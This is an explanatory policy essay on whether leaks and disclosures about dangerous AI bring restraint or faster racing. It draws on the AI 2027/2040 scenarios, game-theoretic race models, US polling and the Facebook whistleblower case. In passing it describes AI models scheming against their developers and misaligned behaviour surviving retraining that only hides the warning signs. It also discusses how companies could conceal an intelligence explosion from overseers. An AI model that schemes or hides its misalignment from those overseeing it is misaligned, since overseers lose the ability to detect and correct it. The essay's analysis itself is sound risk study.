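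Legislators and regulators see little of how companies use AI internally, partly because, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes, legal duties mostly begin when a company releases a system externally. Kolt and colleagues argue that better reporting would help policymakers write more targeted rules. Some developers accept the general point. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* recommends disclosure rules partly to find out whether further regulation is warranted.

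People with grounds to act will bring restraint only if they also have the authority and choose to slow down. Kokotajlo doubts that any part of the US government could stop an AGI project without the president's approval, so convincing Congress might not be enough. Officials might also choose to take over the AI companies instead of slowing them down. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* asked why a worried government would not do this, since it has the legal tools and voters dislike the companies. A nationalized AI project could race just as hard. *AI 2040* includes an AI Transparency Act in 2027, which Kokotajlo told Lawfare matters but leaves the race in place.

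Rivals might show restraint because misaligned AI is dangerous to whoever builds it. In an interview excerpted by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which are very unlikely to explode on their owners. He thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on their developers under current conditions. If he is right, evidence that one company's best model is scheming should worry anyone training a similar model. According to Astral Codex Ten, China would have another reason to accept limits, because it is behind and an enforced tie would be better for it than losing.

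The rival has to believe the evidence, though, and see that its own methods could fail in the same way. It also needs a way to stop that doesn't depend on trusting the other side, which DeepCent lacks in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo points out that the United States and the Soviet Union planned a war together while Soviet spies were inside the Manhattan Project. But the two countries shared an enemy that neither could doubt, and evidence about misaligned AI would probably be much less clear. He has since come to think that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he reasons that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. If so, restraint could begin before China was frightened.

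Managers who expect to be exposed could act differently even if nobody ever leaks. Under Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal, a company publishes a safety plan, and an employee who sees the company break it can tell the government. Ball sees this as a way to enforce the rules without government audits. As an example of an undisclosed violation, Kokotajlo cites the release of GPT-4 in India, which he said went against an agreed safety procedure. The release did no harm, but he wants companies to expect that someone will notice the next violation.

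Disclosure can restrain a company only if employees know enough to report and managers can't easily prevent them from knowing. Labenz suggested that a determined company could force out likely whistleblowers, share less information internally, or drop its written principles and train its models to maximize users' ratings. Ball called his position a bet. He guessed that about 250 people really matter at these companies, and that enough of them have integrity and are too valuable to lose. He thought security concerns were already leading companies to share less information internally, and hoped public discussion would make up for some of the loss. Kokotajlo agreed that companies might push out everyone who would speak up, but still considered whistleblower protections worth having.

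### Research in the open in AI 2040

A single leaked document can give a legislator a reason to hold a hearing, but it doesn't give scientists a model to test or prove to rivals that anyone has stopped. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's recommended course, the American and Chinese governments instead make openness part of how research is done. Kokotajlo calls this "total research transparency." He told 80,000 Hours that companies would publish basically everything about how they train AI models and what happens in their research clusters, but would keep conversations with customers private.

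The plan relies on separating two kinds of data center. Inference data centers run finished models for customers and keep most of that work confidential. Research data centers hold the training runs and experiments. Inside them, no human can directly view the model weights or certain other sensitive data. Anyone can ask to see the rest, including code, experiment records and the AIs' written reasoning. Members of the public can buy computing time there and run their own tests on a half-trained model. A limit of about one megabyte per second on outgoing data makes it hard to smuggle out the weights, and a public database keeps a copy of whatever leaves. American and Chinese monitors check that the companies' logs are complete.

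If OpenBrain had worked this way, outsiders could have seen the results of the noise test on Agent-4 without a memo or a whistleblower. The plan also aims to weaken the motive for taking risks. In 2026 many researchers value being able to read a model's reasoning, but each company has some incentive to develop models with unreadable reasoning, in case these perform better and a rival builds them first. If every company could see the others' methods, such a model would give its developer only a brief advantage.

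The plan's designers considered letting government auditors inspect the research and publish redacted reports. They preferred full openness because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects, and because officials with no other source of technical advice would depend on the companies they regulate. They concede that openness might discourage research into how models misbehave, since a company could no longer hide embarrassing results.

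But in *AI 2040*, the governments first become alarmed and negotiate a deal, and this openness then helps them enforce it. The plan is therefore better evidence about how to maintain a slowdown than about whether disclosure could start one. *AI 2040* puts the chance of something like this plan happening at 5 to 20%.

### The objection about technical secrets

Openness could also help competitors, hostile governments and criminals build dangerous AI. Ball raised this as a concern for national security and economic competition, and Kokotajlo accepts that bad actors would learn some things sooner. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he replies that project leaders and officials tend to exaggerate the harm. He argues that China would probably use spying and hacking to learn most of what a company disclosed anyway, and that a safety case would not help it build AI faster.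 He notes that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did.

This is a good defense of the proposal with Ball, which would reveal that a company had achieved a capability but not how. It is a weaker defense of *AI 2040*, which would publish the methods too. *AI 2040* very roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full openness, compared with 47% if auditors released redacted reports and 14% if researchers could not leave a sealed site or communicate with anyone outside. Redacted reports reduce leakage less than one might expect because researchers can carry many ideas out in their heads.

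They mainly answer that the treaty would slow the discovery of new methods, leaving fewer secrets to steal, and would place nearly all AI chips under inspection. According to Astral Codex Ten, they expect that a country hiding the remaining 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. By the same account, though, such a deal would become impossible once algorithms and chips were good enough to train dangerous AI on a university's hardware. Without a treaty, neither reply justifies publishing a leading company's methods.

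Kokotajlo's point about spying also weakens part of his own case. If China already knows what is happening inside American companies, disclosure won't make China race much harder, but it won't do much to warn China either. American voters, legislators and scientists would learn the most, so any restraint would probably have to begin with them.

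## The case that disclosure speeds up racing or secrecy

Anyone who reads that a company has lost control of a secret AI learns that it is dangerous and that it is powerful enough for the danger to matter. The Times story in *AI 2027*, for example, also describes an AI that can automate most white-collar jobs. A rival, an investor or a general might well be more interested in that ability than in the danger, and the leak would then give them a reason to want such a system sooner. The argument that disclosure leads to restraint depends on people acting on the danger instead.

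### How news of power could win

A rival company would learn that the capability exists and roughly how far behind it is. Any managers who had doubted that automating research was worthwhile could more easily justify moving staff and chips to it once they knew that someone had done it. When the memo leaks in Veld's scenario about competing AIs, NeuroMorph and Elaris merge partly because they feel more urgency to beat OpenBrain. A leak can have this effect only if the rival did not already know and was not already going as fast as it could, and Kokotajlo doubts both. A rival might also discover that it is too far behind to bother. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) mentions earlier research in which firms reveal progress on purpose, to signal strength or to make cautious competitors quit. News of a two-month lead is therefore probably more dangerous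 than news of a two-year lead.

Investors might treat a leak as unusually good evidence of progress, because the company tried to hide what it revealed, and invest more. In the model of competing firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Above a certain market size, the firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. The effect of extra resources on the risk of doom changes direction at that same market size. A leak could also frighten investors by raising the prospect of lawsuits, new regulation or a government shutdown of the project.

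Government officials could decide that a system this powerful is a military asset. The American weapons programs that followed leaks about the hydrogen bomb and the Gaither Report are possible precedents. Officials might pay for faster work, classify the results and require security clearances. In *AI 2027*, the White House responds to the leak partly by expanding its contract with OpenBrain. Government control could give cautious officials a way to stop the work, but it leads to racing if officials fear losing to another country more than they fear the AI.

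After a leak, managers would look for the leaker and limit who could read the next memo. They would have most reason to shut out the people who wrote or agreed with the leaked one, who are also the people most likely to notice the next problem. Spying can prompt the same reaction. After China steals Agent-2, OpenBrain pushes out AI safety sympathizers, months before its memo reaches the Times. Disclosure is to blame only for the secrecy that spies and competitors would not have caused anyway.

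### Why a company might hide rapid progress

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses why a company might hide that its AI was rapidly improving itself. The author thinks such secrecy is somewhat unlikely but plausible enough to worry about.

Some motives for secrecy are commercial. A company whose best models mostly do AI research gains less from showing them to customers, and competitors who heard about an intelligence explosion might increase their efforts because they expected the winner to take everything. A company might also fear that a foreign state would steal a system able to automate research and quickly catch up. Its government might want the project kept secret for military reasons, or the company might hide its progress from the government for fear that officials would slow, stop or nationalize the project.

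A leak would make several of these fears more concrete. Managers who had only imagined a public backlash would have lived through one, and they could still hide the next model.

The author also thinks AI would make secrets easier to keep. A very small team of scientists could direct thousands of AI workers, which cannot leave the building and whose memories the company can erase. Other AIs could monitor employees' computers, identify likely whistleblowers so managers could keep them off sensitive projects, and give each person only the information they needed. The author guesses that an intelligence explosion would cost roughly $10 billion to $100 billion. A company might raise that much without revealing its best model, especially if it kept selling weaker ones.

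The post concedes that companies may need customers to use their latest models in order to improve them, that foreign spies would probably find out anyway, that satellites can photograph the data centers, and that raising money is much easier in public. A commenter adds that cheap models can already do much of what expensive ones do, so competition reduces the value of each further gain. The commenter also thinks that the evidence so far counts against secrecy, and that if only one or two companies were capable of an intelligence explosion, governments would know whom to police. The author replies that if a company released models at the usual pace while its research accelerated, progress could look smooth inside the company and sudden outside it.

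The point about competition fits a company that depends on selling its best model. It applies less to one that has stopped doing so, which is the case the post is about. Another comment suggests that constantly arranging fake leaks about intelligence explosions would be an easier way for a company to weaken whistleblowers than silencing them, because people would then dismiss a real leak as more hype. This would work best against a short claim without documents.

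### An insider's warning that called for speed

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team until the company fired him in April 2024, accusing him of leaking information. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that warned the public about what he expected AI companies to build. He thought AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, and that it could automate AI research and produce superintelligence soon afterwards. He called controlling such systems an unsolved technical problem and said things could easily go wrong during an intelligence explosion.

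His recommendations were nevertheless mostly about winning. He wanted AI companies to protect their secrets from China far better, and he wanted the United States to build the necessary power plants and data centers at home. He expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 and thought it necessary. He also argued from safety that a country with a comfortable lead could give up some of it to work on alignment at the critical moment, while two countries that were nearly tied could not risk pausing.

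Aschenbrenner called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, written by a philosophy teacher, quotes the passage as a common answer to students who ask why nobody stops. Aschenbrenner reasoned that if the American and Chinese governments believed in AGI enough to take its risks seriously, they would also realize that economic and military dominance was at stake. If he is right, anyone who convinces a government that AGI is dangerous will also convince it of how much it could gain from AGI.

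Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo had both worked at OpenAI, expected AGI within a few years and thought alignment was unsolved. Yet Aschenbrenner called for tighter secrecy and a national effort, while Kokotajlo came to call for openness and regulation. They disagreed less about the technology than about whether a rival would ever stop, which newspaper readers and senators would also have to judge. Aschenbrenner also founded an investment fund that bets on the growth he predicted in his public warning. It is hard to tell whether his essays made anyone race, because companies and officials already had plenty of reasons to build quickly.

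### A model in which knowledge increases the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical version of the worry about showing rivals where they stand. It models several teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

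Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, but thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1. The parameter µ sets how much skill matters. If µ is large, teams usually differ in skill by more than the one point a team can gain by dropping all precautions.

The three researchers then look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice, under three conditions: the teams know nobody's capability, including their own; each team knows only its own; or each team knows everyone's. The case below has two teams and uses e = 1 and µ = 2, which are convenient values rather than estimates.

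Suppose neither team knows its own capability or the other's, and both choose complete safety. Each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/2. But it now risks a disaster in the half of races it would have won anyway, which lowers its chance of winning safely by ε/2. The two effects cancel, so both teams stay at complete safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

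In the next case, each team knows its own capability, x. If the rival sets its safety level at half its capability, a team that chooses safety level s wins with probability x − s, and its expected payoff is s(x − s). That payoff is highest when s = x/2, so the team's best reply is to follow the same rule. When both teams follow it, the more capable one always wins. The winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 1/3.

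When both capabilities are public, the weaker team knows it will lose unless it cuts corners. With e = 1 it has nothing to lose, so it is prepared to abandon safety entirely. The leader can stay ahead only by limiting its own safety level to the size of its lead, Δ, or to 1 if the lead is larger than that. A lead of size Δ has probability density (2 − Δ)/2, so the risk of disaster is

∫₀¹ (1 − Δ)(2 − Δ)/2 dΔ = 5/12, or about 42%.

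If two strong teams have capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8 and each knows only its own, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.95 and runs a 5% risk. If each also knows the other's capability, the leader's safety level falls to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%. Public knowledge leads two teams of any strength to take large risks if their capabilities are close, whereas under private knowledge a winner does so only if its own capability is low, which requires both teams to be weak.

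Public knowledge helps when the gap in capability is wide. If the capabilities are 1 and 0, a leader who can see the gap raises its safety from 0.5 to 1. In the case above, the harm in close races outweighs the benefit in lopsided ones, but other values reverse this. The table also shows the result when both enmity and µ are 0.5.

| What each team knows | Risk at e = 1, µ = 2 | Risk at e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 |
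|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, complete ignorance is always safest, but a move from private to public knowledge can raise or lower the risk. Their general rule that more knowledge means more danger is therefore broader than their formulas support. A leak would usually move knowledge from private to public, since companies have at least some idea of their own abilities.

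### When luck plays a part

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the best score wins every time. Real research involves luck, and in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add it to a similar race between two states. Their new variable, decisiveness, measures how reliably a better score leads to victory. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂ and decisiveness is m, the first state wins with probability

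e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)),

where e is now the mathematical constant. A lead of 0.1 wins about 52% of the time when m is 1, 73% when m is 10, and practically always when m is 100.

When the model includes luck, public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge unless decisiveness (m) is high. For one set of values, with strong enmity, public knowledge becomes the riskier of the two above m = 6, the point at which a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. Below that point, two states that can see they are level don't gain much by cutting safety, so they cut it less. A state that knows its own capability is low, but doesn't know its rival's, has more reason to keep cutting safety. Keeping states ignorant of all capabilities, including their own, remains at least as safe as private knowledge.

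The three authors compare their results with past races. They argue that the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 made the United States hurry because it revealed a close rival, while South Africa's hidden nuclear program did not set off a race with its neighbors. These cases fit the model but are weak tests of it, because a satellite race carries little of the shared risk that the model describes, and South Africa's rivals may have lacked the means to race even if they had known about the program.

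The effect of a leak in an AI takeover scenario depends mainly on how decisive the race has become. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end. The memo in *AI 2027* leaks when AI research is moving at 50 times its normal pace and the leading American and Chinese projects are two months apart. This looks like a close race at high decisiveness, where public knowledge of capabilities does the most harm. A leak a few years earlier, or one that revealed a very wide gap, could make the same race safer.

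### News about the danger itself

In both models, people learn only about capabilities. A team that chooses a safety level of 0.9 knows that its AI has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. It cannot learn from a newspaper that the true figure is 70%, although this is what the alignment researchers at OpenBrain are trying to tell everyone. Emery-Xu and colleagues come closest to modelling such news when they vary the damage a disaster would do. They find that expected safety rises, or at least does not fall, as the average damage increases. But they compare separate races, and no state changes its mind about the danger during a race.

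This example uses invented numbers to show what such news could do. Two developers each decide whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 6. If only one races, it gets a prize of 10 and the other gets 2. If both race, each is equally likely to get 10 or 2, for an average of 6. A disaster leaves both with 0. At first, they believe that the chance of disaster is 10% if one races and 20% if both do. After a leak, they believe that the chances are 50% and 75%. In the last row, they also come to believe from the leak that the AI is more powerful than they thought, which raises the prize to 14.

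| What both developers believe | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Before the leak | Race 9, hold back 6 | Race 4.8, hold back 1.8 |
| The AI is more dangerous | Race 5, hold back 6 | Race 1.5, hold back 1 |
| It is more dangerous and more powerful | Race 7, hold back 6 | Race 2, hold back 1 |

Before the leak, a developer does best by racing, whatever its rival does. News of danger makes holding back the better choice if the rival also holds back, but news of power then makes racing the better choice again whatever the rival does. The last row assumes that developers who share AI peacefully gain nothing extra when it is more powerful. If the payoff from mutual restraint also rose, for example from 6 to 8, a developer would again do best by holding back when its rival did.

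Even in the middle row, a developer that expects its rival to race should race too. For both to hold back, both must believe the memo and each must expect the other to act on it. If only one believes it, the other will keep racing, so the believer should race too. The example also assumes that two developers racing are more dangerous than one. If one reckless developer were as dangerous as two, its rival would give up the prize by holding back without reducing the danger, however frightening the news.

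Some executives describe preferences like those in the middle row. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told an interviewer at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both in *Racing to Ruin*.

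More careful models have similar turning points. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model states that can either race toward superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. As the states come to see losing control as more harmful, the model can move from a race, to a situation in which both would pause if they trusted each other, to one in which each pauses out of self-interest. A larger advantage for the winner narrows the conditions under which they pause. In another outcome, the leader is frightened enough to pause, but the state behind it sees a chance to overtake. A leak from the leading company could bring this about if people in its own country believed the evidence but foreign leaders suspected a trick. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to ban superintelligence until it is safe.

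*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate, g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety. Each firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β. The firms cannot sustain a joint slowdown if the effective rate of disaster is below (1 − g)(α − β), and racing forever is no longer an equilibrium if that rate is above (1 − g)α. Between these values, either a joint slowdown or permanent racing can be sustained.

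With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so news that raised the perceived rate from 0.4 to 0.9 would make a slowdown possible but not guarantee it. In the paper's example at 0.9, a firm slightly ahead of a rival that never slows down earns 0.3448 by racing at once. It earns 0.3396 by slowing to the pace of safety research until the rival catches up and then racing. This small difference is enough to keep the firm racing. News of AI's power would resemble an increase in α, which raises both cutoffs, so it would take more frightening evidence to produce the same restraint.

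All of this assumes that people can see what their rivals are doing. Transparency usually helps, but in *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can't start again, firms with moderate trust in each other may respond to somewhat better monitoring by waiting for the other to stop first. Very fast monitoring removes this problem.

Secrecy does more damage. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* considers a case where each firm sees only its rival's deployed models, which lag behind the rival's internal models by a time L. A firm that breaks a mutual slowdown can then race unseen and gain a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival reacts. At moderate levels of danger, the slowdown lasts only if L is short enough. If managers responded to a leak by hiding their internal models for longer, they would increase L and might prevent a slowdown that the leak had made both sides want.

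## The case that disclosure changes little

On the deflationary view, news mostly doesn't change what developers do. People read the story, managers and officials respond visibly, and the project continues at nearly the same speed. The models of racing, by contrast, are based on the assumption that news does change what developers do, for better or worse.

### How companies and officials absorb a warning

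Somebody who wants to continue a project can answer a worrying memo without refuting it, by showing that experts disagree about it. They usually will if the evidence is circumstantial. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* predicted that the 2024 "right to warn" letter would work like a Rorschach test. People who already feared AI would be glad that some insiders took the danger seriously, and skeptics would see another dire warning without compelling evidence. A memo with test results should be more persuasive than a letter with few specifics, but in the *AI 2027* scenario, even OpenBrain's own researchers disagree about the same results.

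After a disclosure, management can offer a quick fix. Platformer describes a pattern at Meta, Google and Twitter. A company hires idealistic people to build safeguards, then loses interest as commercial pressure grows. When some of them complain in public, it breaks up their team and announces that the work is now everyone's responsibility. A technical fix is harder to criticize than this kind of reorganization. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, retraining removes the warning signs but not the misalignment, and everyone who voted to continue can say in good faith that the company dealt with the problem.

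Public attention also fades by itself, as the economist Anthony Downs described in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). People discover a problem with alarm and feel confident that society can solve it. Then they realize what they would have to sacrifice for a solution, and they gradually lose interest although the problem remains. For AI, a solution might bring lower share prices, delayed medical research and the fear of losing to China.

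Finally, the officials who could stop the project may already know what a leak reveals. Kokotajlo expects company leaders to brief the president early, and in *AI 2027* the government has personnel inside OpenBrain months before the leak. If officials saw the evidence and chose to continue, a newspaper story gives them no new reason to stop except public anger, so its effect depends on how strong that anger is and how long it lasts. This argument is weaker if officials knew only what the company told them, because someone who received a reassuring summary would learn something from the full memo.

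### Five steps at 70%

Suppose a disclosure leads to restraint only if five things happen: an insider sees and recognizes the evidence, the insider gets it out, people outside are convinced, the resulting pressure lasts until someone makes a decision, and whoever has the authority chooses to slow down. If each step has a 70% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance that all five succeed is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The 70% is only illustrative, but it shows that disclosure can be unlikely to lead to restraint even when each step is likely to succeed.

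Multiplying in this way is correct if 70% is the chance of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded. People more often estimate each step separately, and then the answer depends on how the steps are correlated. Suppose that half the time the evidence is dramatic and every step has a 90% chance, while the other half it is murky and every step has a 50% chance. Each step still succeeds 70% of the time on average, but the chance of all five rises to

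(0.9⁵ + 0.5⁵) / 2 ≈ 31%.

If the same circumstances decided all five steps at once, the chance of restraint would be 70%. But correlation between the steps can also lower that chance. A company probably guards its most alarming system most closely, so the evidence that would best convince the public may be the hardest to get out. In the extreme case, at least one step always fails, so the chance of restraint is zero.

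The number of steps is also a choice. Splitting each of the five steps in two and keeping 70% for each would put the overall chance below 3%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this way of making things look improbable the "multiple-stage fallacy." The calculation is therefore poor evidence for any particular figure, but it is more useful for showing how much modest improvements would matter. Raising every step from 70% to 90% would raise the overall chance from 17% to 59%.

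### What Americans tell pollsters about AI

A leak would reach a public that is already worried. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults from September 2026, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from the same month in which about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while somewhat fewer than half thought the same about competing with China.

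Support for stopping AI development depends heavily on the options respondents are given. Respondents to Politico's poll, reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), chose between pausing and continuing. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* gives the results of a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, on a proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) covers only Georgia and concerns who should regulate AI.

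| Poll | Sample and date | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | US adults, September 2026 | How fast is AI developing? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, released September 30, 2026 | What should US AI companies do? (four options) | Slow down 47%, stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated 30% |
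| Politico, in The Blaze | 2,064 US adults online, September 13–15, 2026 | Pause AI development to reduce risks, or continue? | Pause 48%, continue 31%, don't know 22% |
| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | More than 1,300 likely voters, September 2026 | Pause advanced AI for now and permanently ban superintelligence? | Support 68%, oppose 25% |
| The Atlanta Journal-Constitution | 1,000 likely Georgia voters by telephone, October 7–15, 2026 | Should the government do more to regulate AI, or should companies regulate themselves? | Government, nearly 70% |

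Only 30% chose to stop AI when they could choose to slow it down instead, so the 68% who liked the Sanders and Casar proposal probably include many who would accept a slowdown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on 2,051 adults questioned on September 16–18, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

They also worry more about other AI risks than about misalignment. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos in which 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, 65% a high risk of many lost jobs, and 33% a high risk of human extinction. After a leak, the public could easily push to protect jobs or to block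 data centers, which 61% of the Georgia voters opposed. Blocking data centers might slow AI down, but it would not get anyone to examine the model in the memo.

It is unclear whether a summer of alarming news changed many minds. By September 2026, AI companies had disclosed several cyberattacks by their own agents, and a series of researchers had resigned with public warnings. Yet 53% of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll said AI would do them more harm than good in daily life, little changed from March. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a larger shift in opinion. In its September 18–21 survey, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

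### The 4% forecast

All of these polls mention AI in their questions. Gallup (2026) instead asks an open question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?", and sorts the answers into categories. Its table of results, *Most Important Problem*, had no separate line for AI in September 2026. The nearest category, the advancement of computers and technology, got 1%. The results are very different when people are given a list of fears. According to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), a Chapman University survey from that spring ranked AI harming the political process third and AI hurting the economy seventh, both above climate change.

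*AI 2027* forecasts that in 2027, before the leak, only 4% of Americans will name AI as the country's most important problem in Gallup's poll, even though AIs will be able to hack on their own. A critic thought this underestimated public discontent. The AI Futures Project replied that the scariest capabilities would stay secret, and that even problems that worry a lot of people tend to score low in the poll. Climate change had scored 1% the month before, and the group doubted that hacker AIs would cause more than four times as much concern.

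The forecast is for 2027, but the result from September 2026 supports the second reason. Climate and the environment again got 1%, and AI did no better, even though some of its scarier capabilities were no longer secret. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, found that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities.

The rise to 20% after the leak looks harder to achieve. In Gallup's November 2026 poll, about 20% named inflation or the cost of living and 16% named the economy in general, according to the Ukrainian outlet UA.News' *Задоволеність ситуацією у США впала до 18%*. A leaked memo would have to make AI about as big a public concern as prices were then. The share naming terrorism did jump from almost zero before the attacks of September 11, 2001, to 46% the month after. But those attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, while the memo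 reports odd test results.

When few people name AI as the top problem, an official can ignore the majority on AI without losing many votes. About four in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on the issue, so even voters who care about it have no obvious party to reward. New laws are still possible, since Congress passed its largest climate law in 2022, when only a few percent of Americans named the environment as the top problem.

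### When a sudden event changes policy

In political science, a focusing event is one that suddenly draws attention to a problem. John Kingdon used the term in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on 247 interviews with people involved in federal health and transportation policy. He concluded that a crisis or disaster rarely by itself puts a subject on the agenda. It usually has to confirm a worry people already have, or similar events have to follow it.

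Attention is also only one of the three things Kingdon thought a new policy needs. Specialists must already have a workable proposal, and the political climate must favor it. He called the short period when all three are present a policy window. It closes when officials feel they have dealt with the problem, when they try to act and fail, or when another crisis draws their attention away.

Thomas Birkland tested the idea on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at the same time. The March 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska fits this definition well. Congress had argued about oil spill liability for more than a decade before the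 accident, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months afterward. Environmental groups were ready to use the spill. Hurricanes do more damage, but few organized groups demand better preparation for them, and Congress has tended to respond with relief money.

By this definition, the leaked memo in *AI 2027* is a weak focusing event. It is sudden and reveals the possibility of great harm, but it has no identifiable victims, and the White House knows much of the story before the public does, which gives officials time to prepare an explanation. The hospital deaths in Veld's scenario fit the definition much better, and there Congress passes a law in response.

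Two of Kingdon's three conditions looked fairly favorable in late 2026. The public was worried, and legislators had proposals to work from, including the one by Sanders and Casar. The third, the political climate, was much less favorable at the federal level. President Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax," The Pulse of NH reports, and in September he and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary agreement under which the companies police themselves. An agreement like this can close a policy window, because officials can say they have acted.

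### Facebook after Frances Haugen

Few corporate disclosures have had as much publicity as Frances Haugen's. Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before she left in 2021 and gave them to The Wall Street Journal, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Journal began publishing stories based on them in September. According to one presentation, Instagram, which Facebook owns, made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Haugen revealed her identity on the television program *60 Minutes* on October 3 and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later.

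Facebook responded in most of the ways the deflationary view predicts. It argued that reporters had misread small studies, some with only about 40 teenagers. Before Haugen appeared on television, it paused work on a version of Instagram for children. It also made some internal discussion groups private to reduce leaks, so fewer employees could see the kind of material she had copied.

The senators who led the hearing, Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022. It would have required platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors from certain harms. The Senate passed it 91–3 in July 2024, but that Congress ended in January 2025 without a House vote. Despite more than three years of attention and almost no open opposition in the Senate, there was still no federal law.

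Lawmakers elsewhere did more. Haugen testified to a committee of the British Parliament in October 2021 and to the European Parliament in November. In April 2022 the EU agreed on its Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they create, undergo audits and give approved researchers access to data. Britain passed its Online Safety Act in October 2023. California passed a law on designing online services for children in September 2022, although a federal judge blocked it a year later.

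Haugen can't take full credit for the European laws. The European Commission had already proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, and the British government had published a draft of its bill in May 2021. This is roughly what Kingdon would predict. Her evidence was most useful to legislators who already had a draft law and a government that wanted to pass it. It got at least as much attention in Washington, but Congress had no bill that both chambers were ready to pass.

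The Facebook case differs from AI in ways that could make an AI disclosure either less or more effective. Parents could see the harm Haugen described by watching their own children, but people can't observe a model's hidden goals this way. Facebook's documents also contained no evidence that its product might kill everyone, and legislators did not have to act quickly.

### Effects that take longer than a year

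Much of what follows a disclosure happens after the first year. By October 2022, Haugen's disclosure had been followed by little more than one state law and a European law that was already in progress. By October 2023, Britain had passed its Online Safety Act, and 41 states and the District of Columbia had sued Meta, Facebook's renamed parent company, over harm to young users. A group of state attorneys general had opened the investigation behind those lawsuits in November 2021. Delays like these are normal when officials have to gather evidence, draft rules and defend them in court.

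Several disclosures can also make restraint likely even if each one alone is unlikely to bring it. If each of five independent disclosures has a 17% chance of bringing restraint, there is a 60% chance that at least one will. The AI Futures Project reasons the same way about other shocks to AI progress, such as a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest. If each has a 30% chance, at least one of them probably happens.

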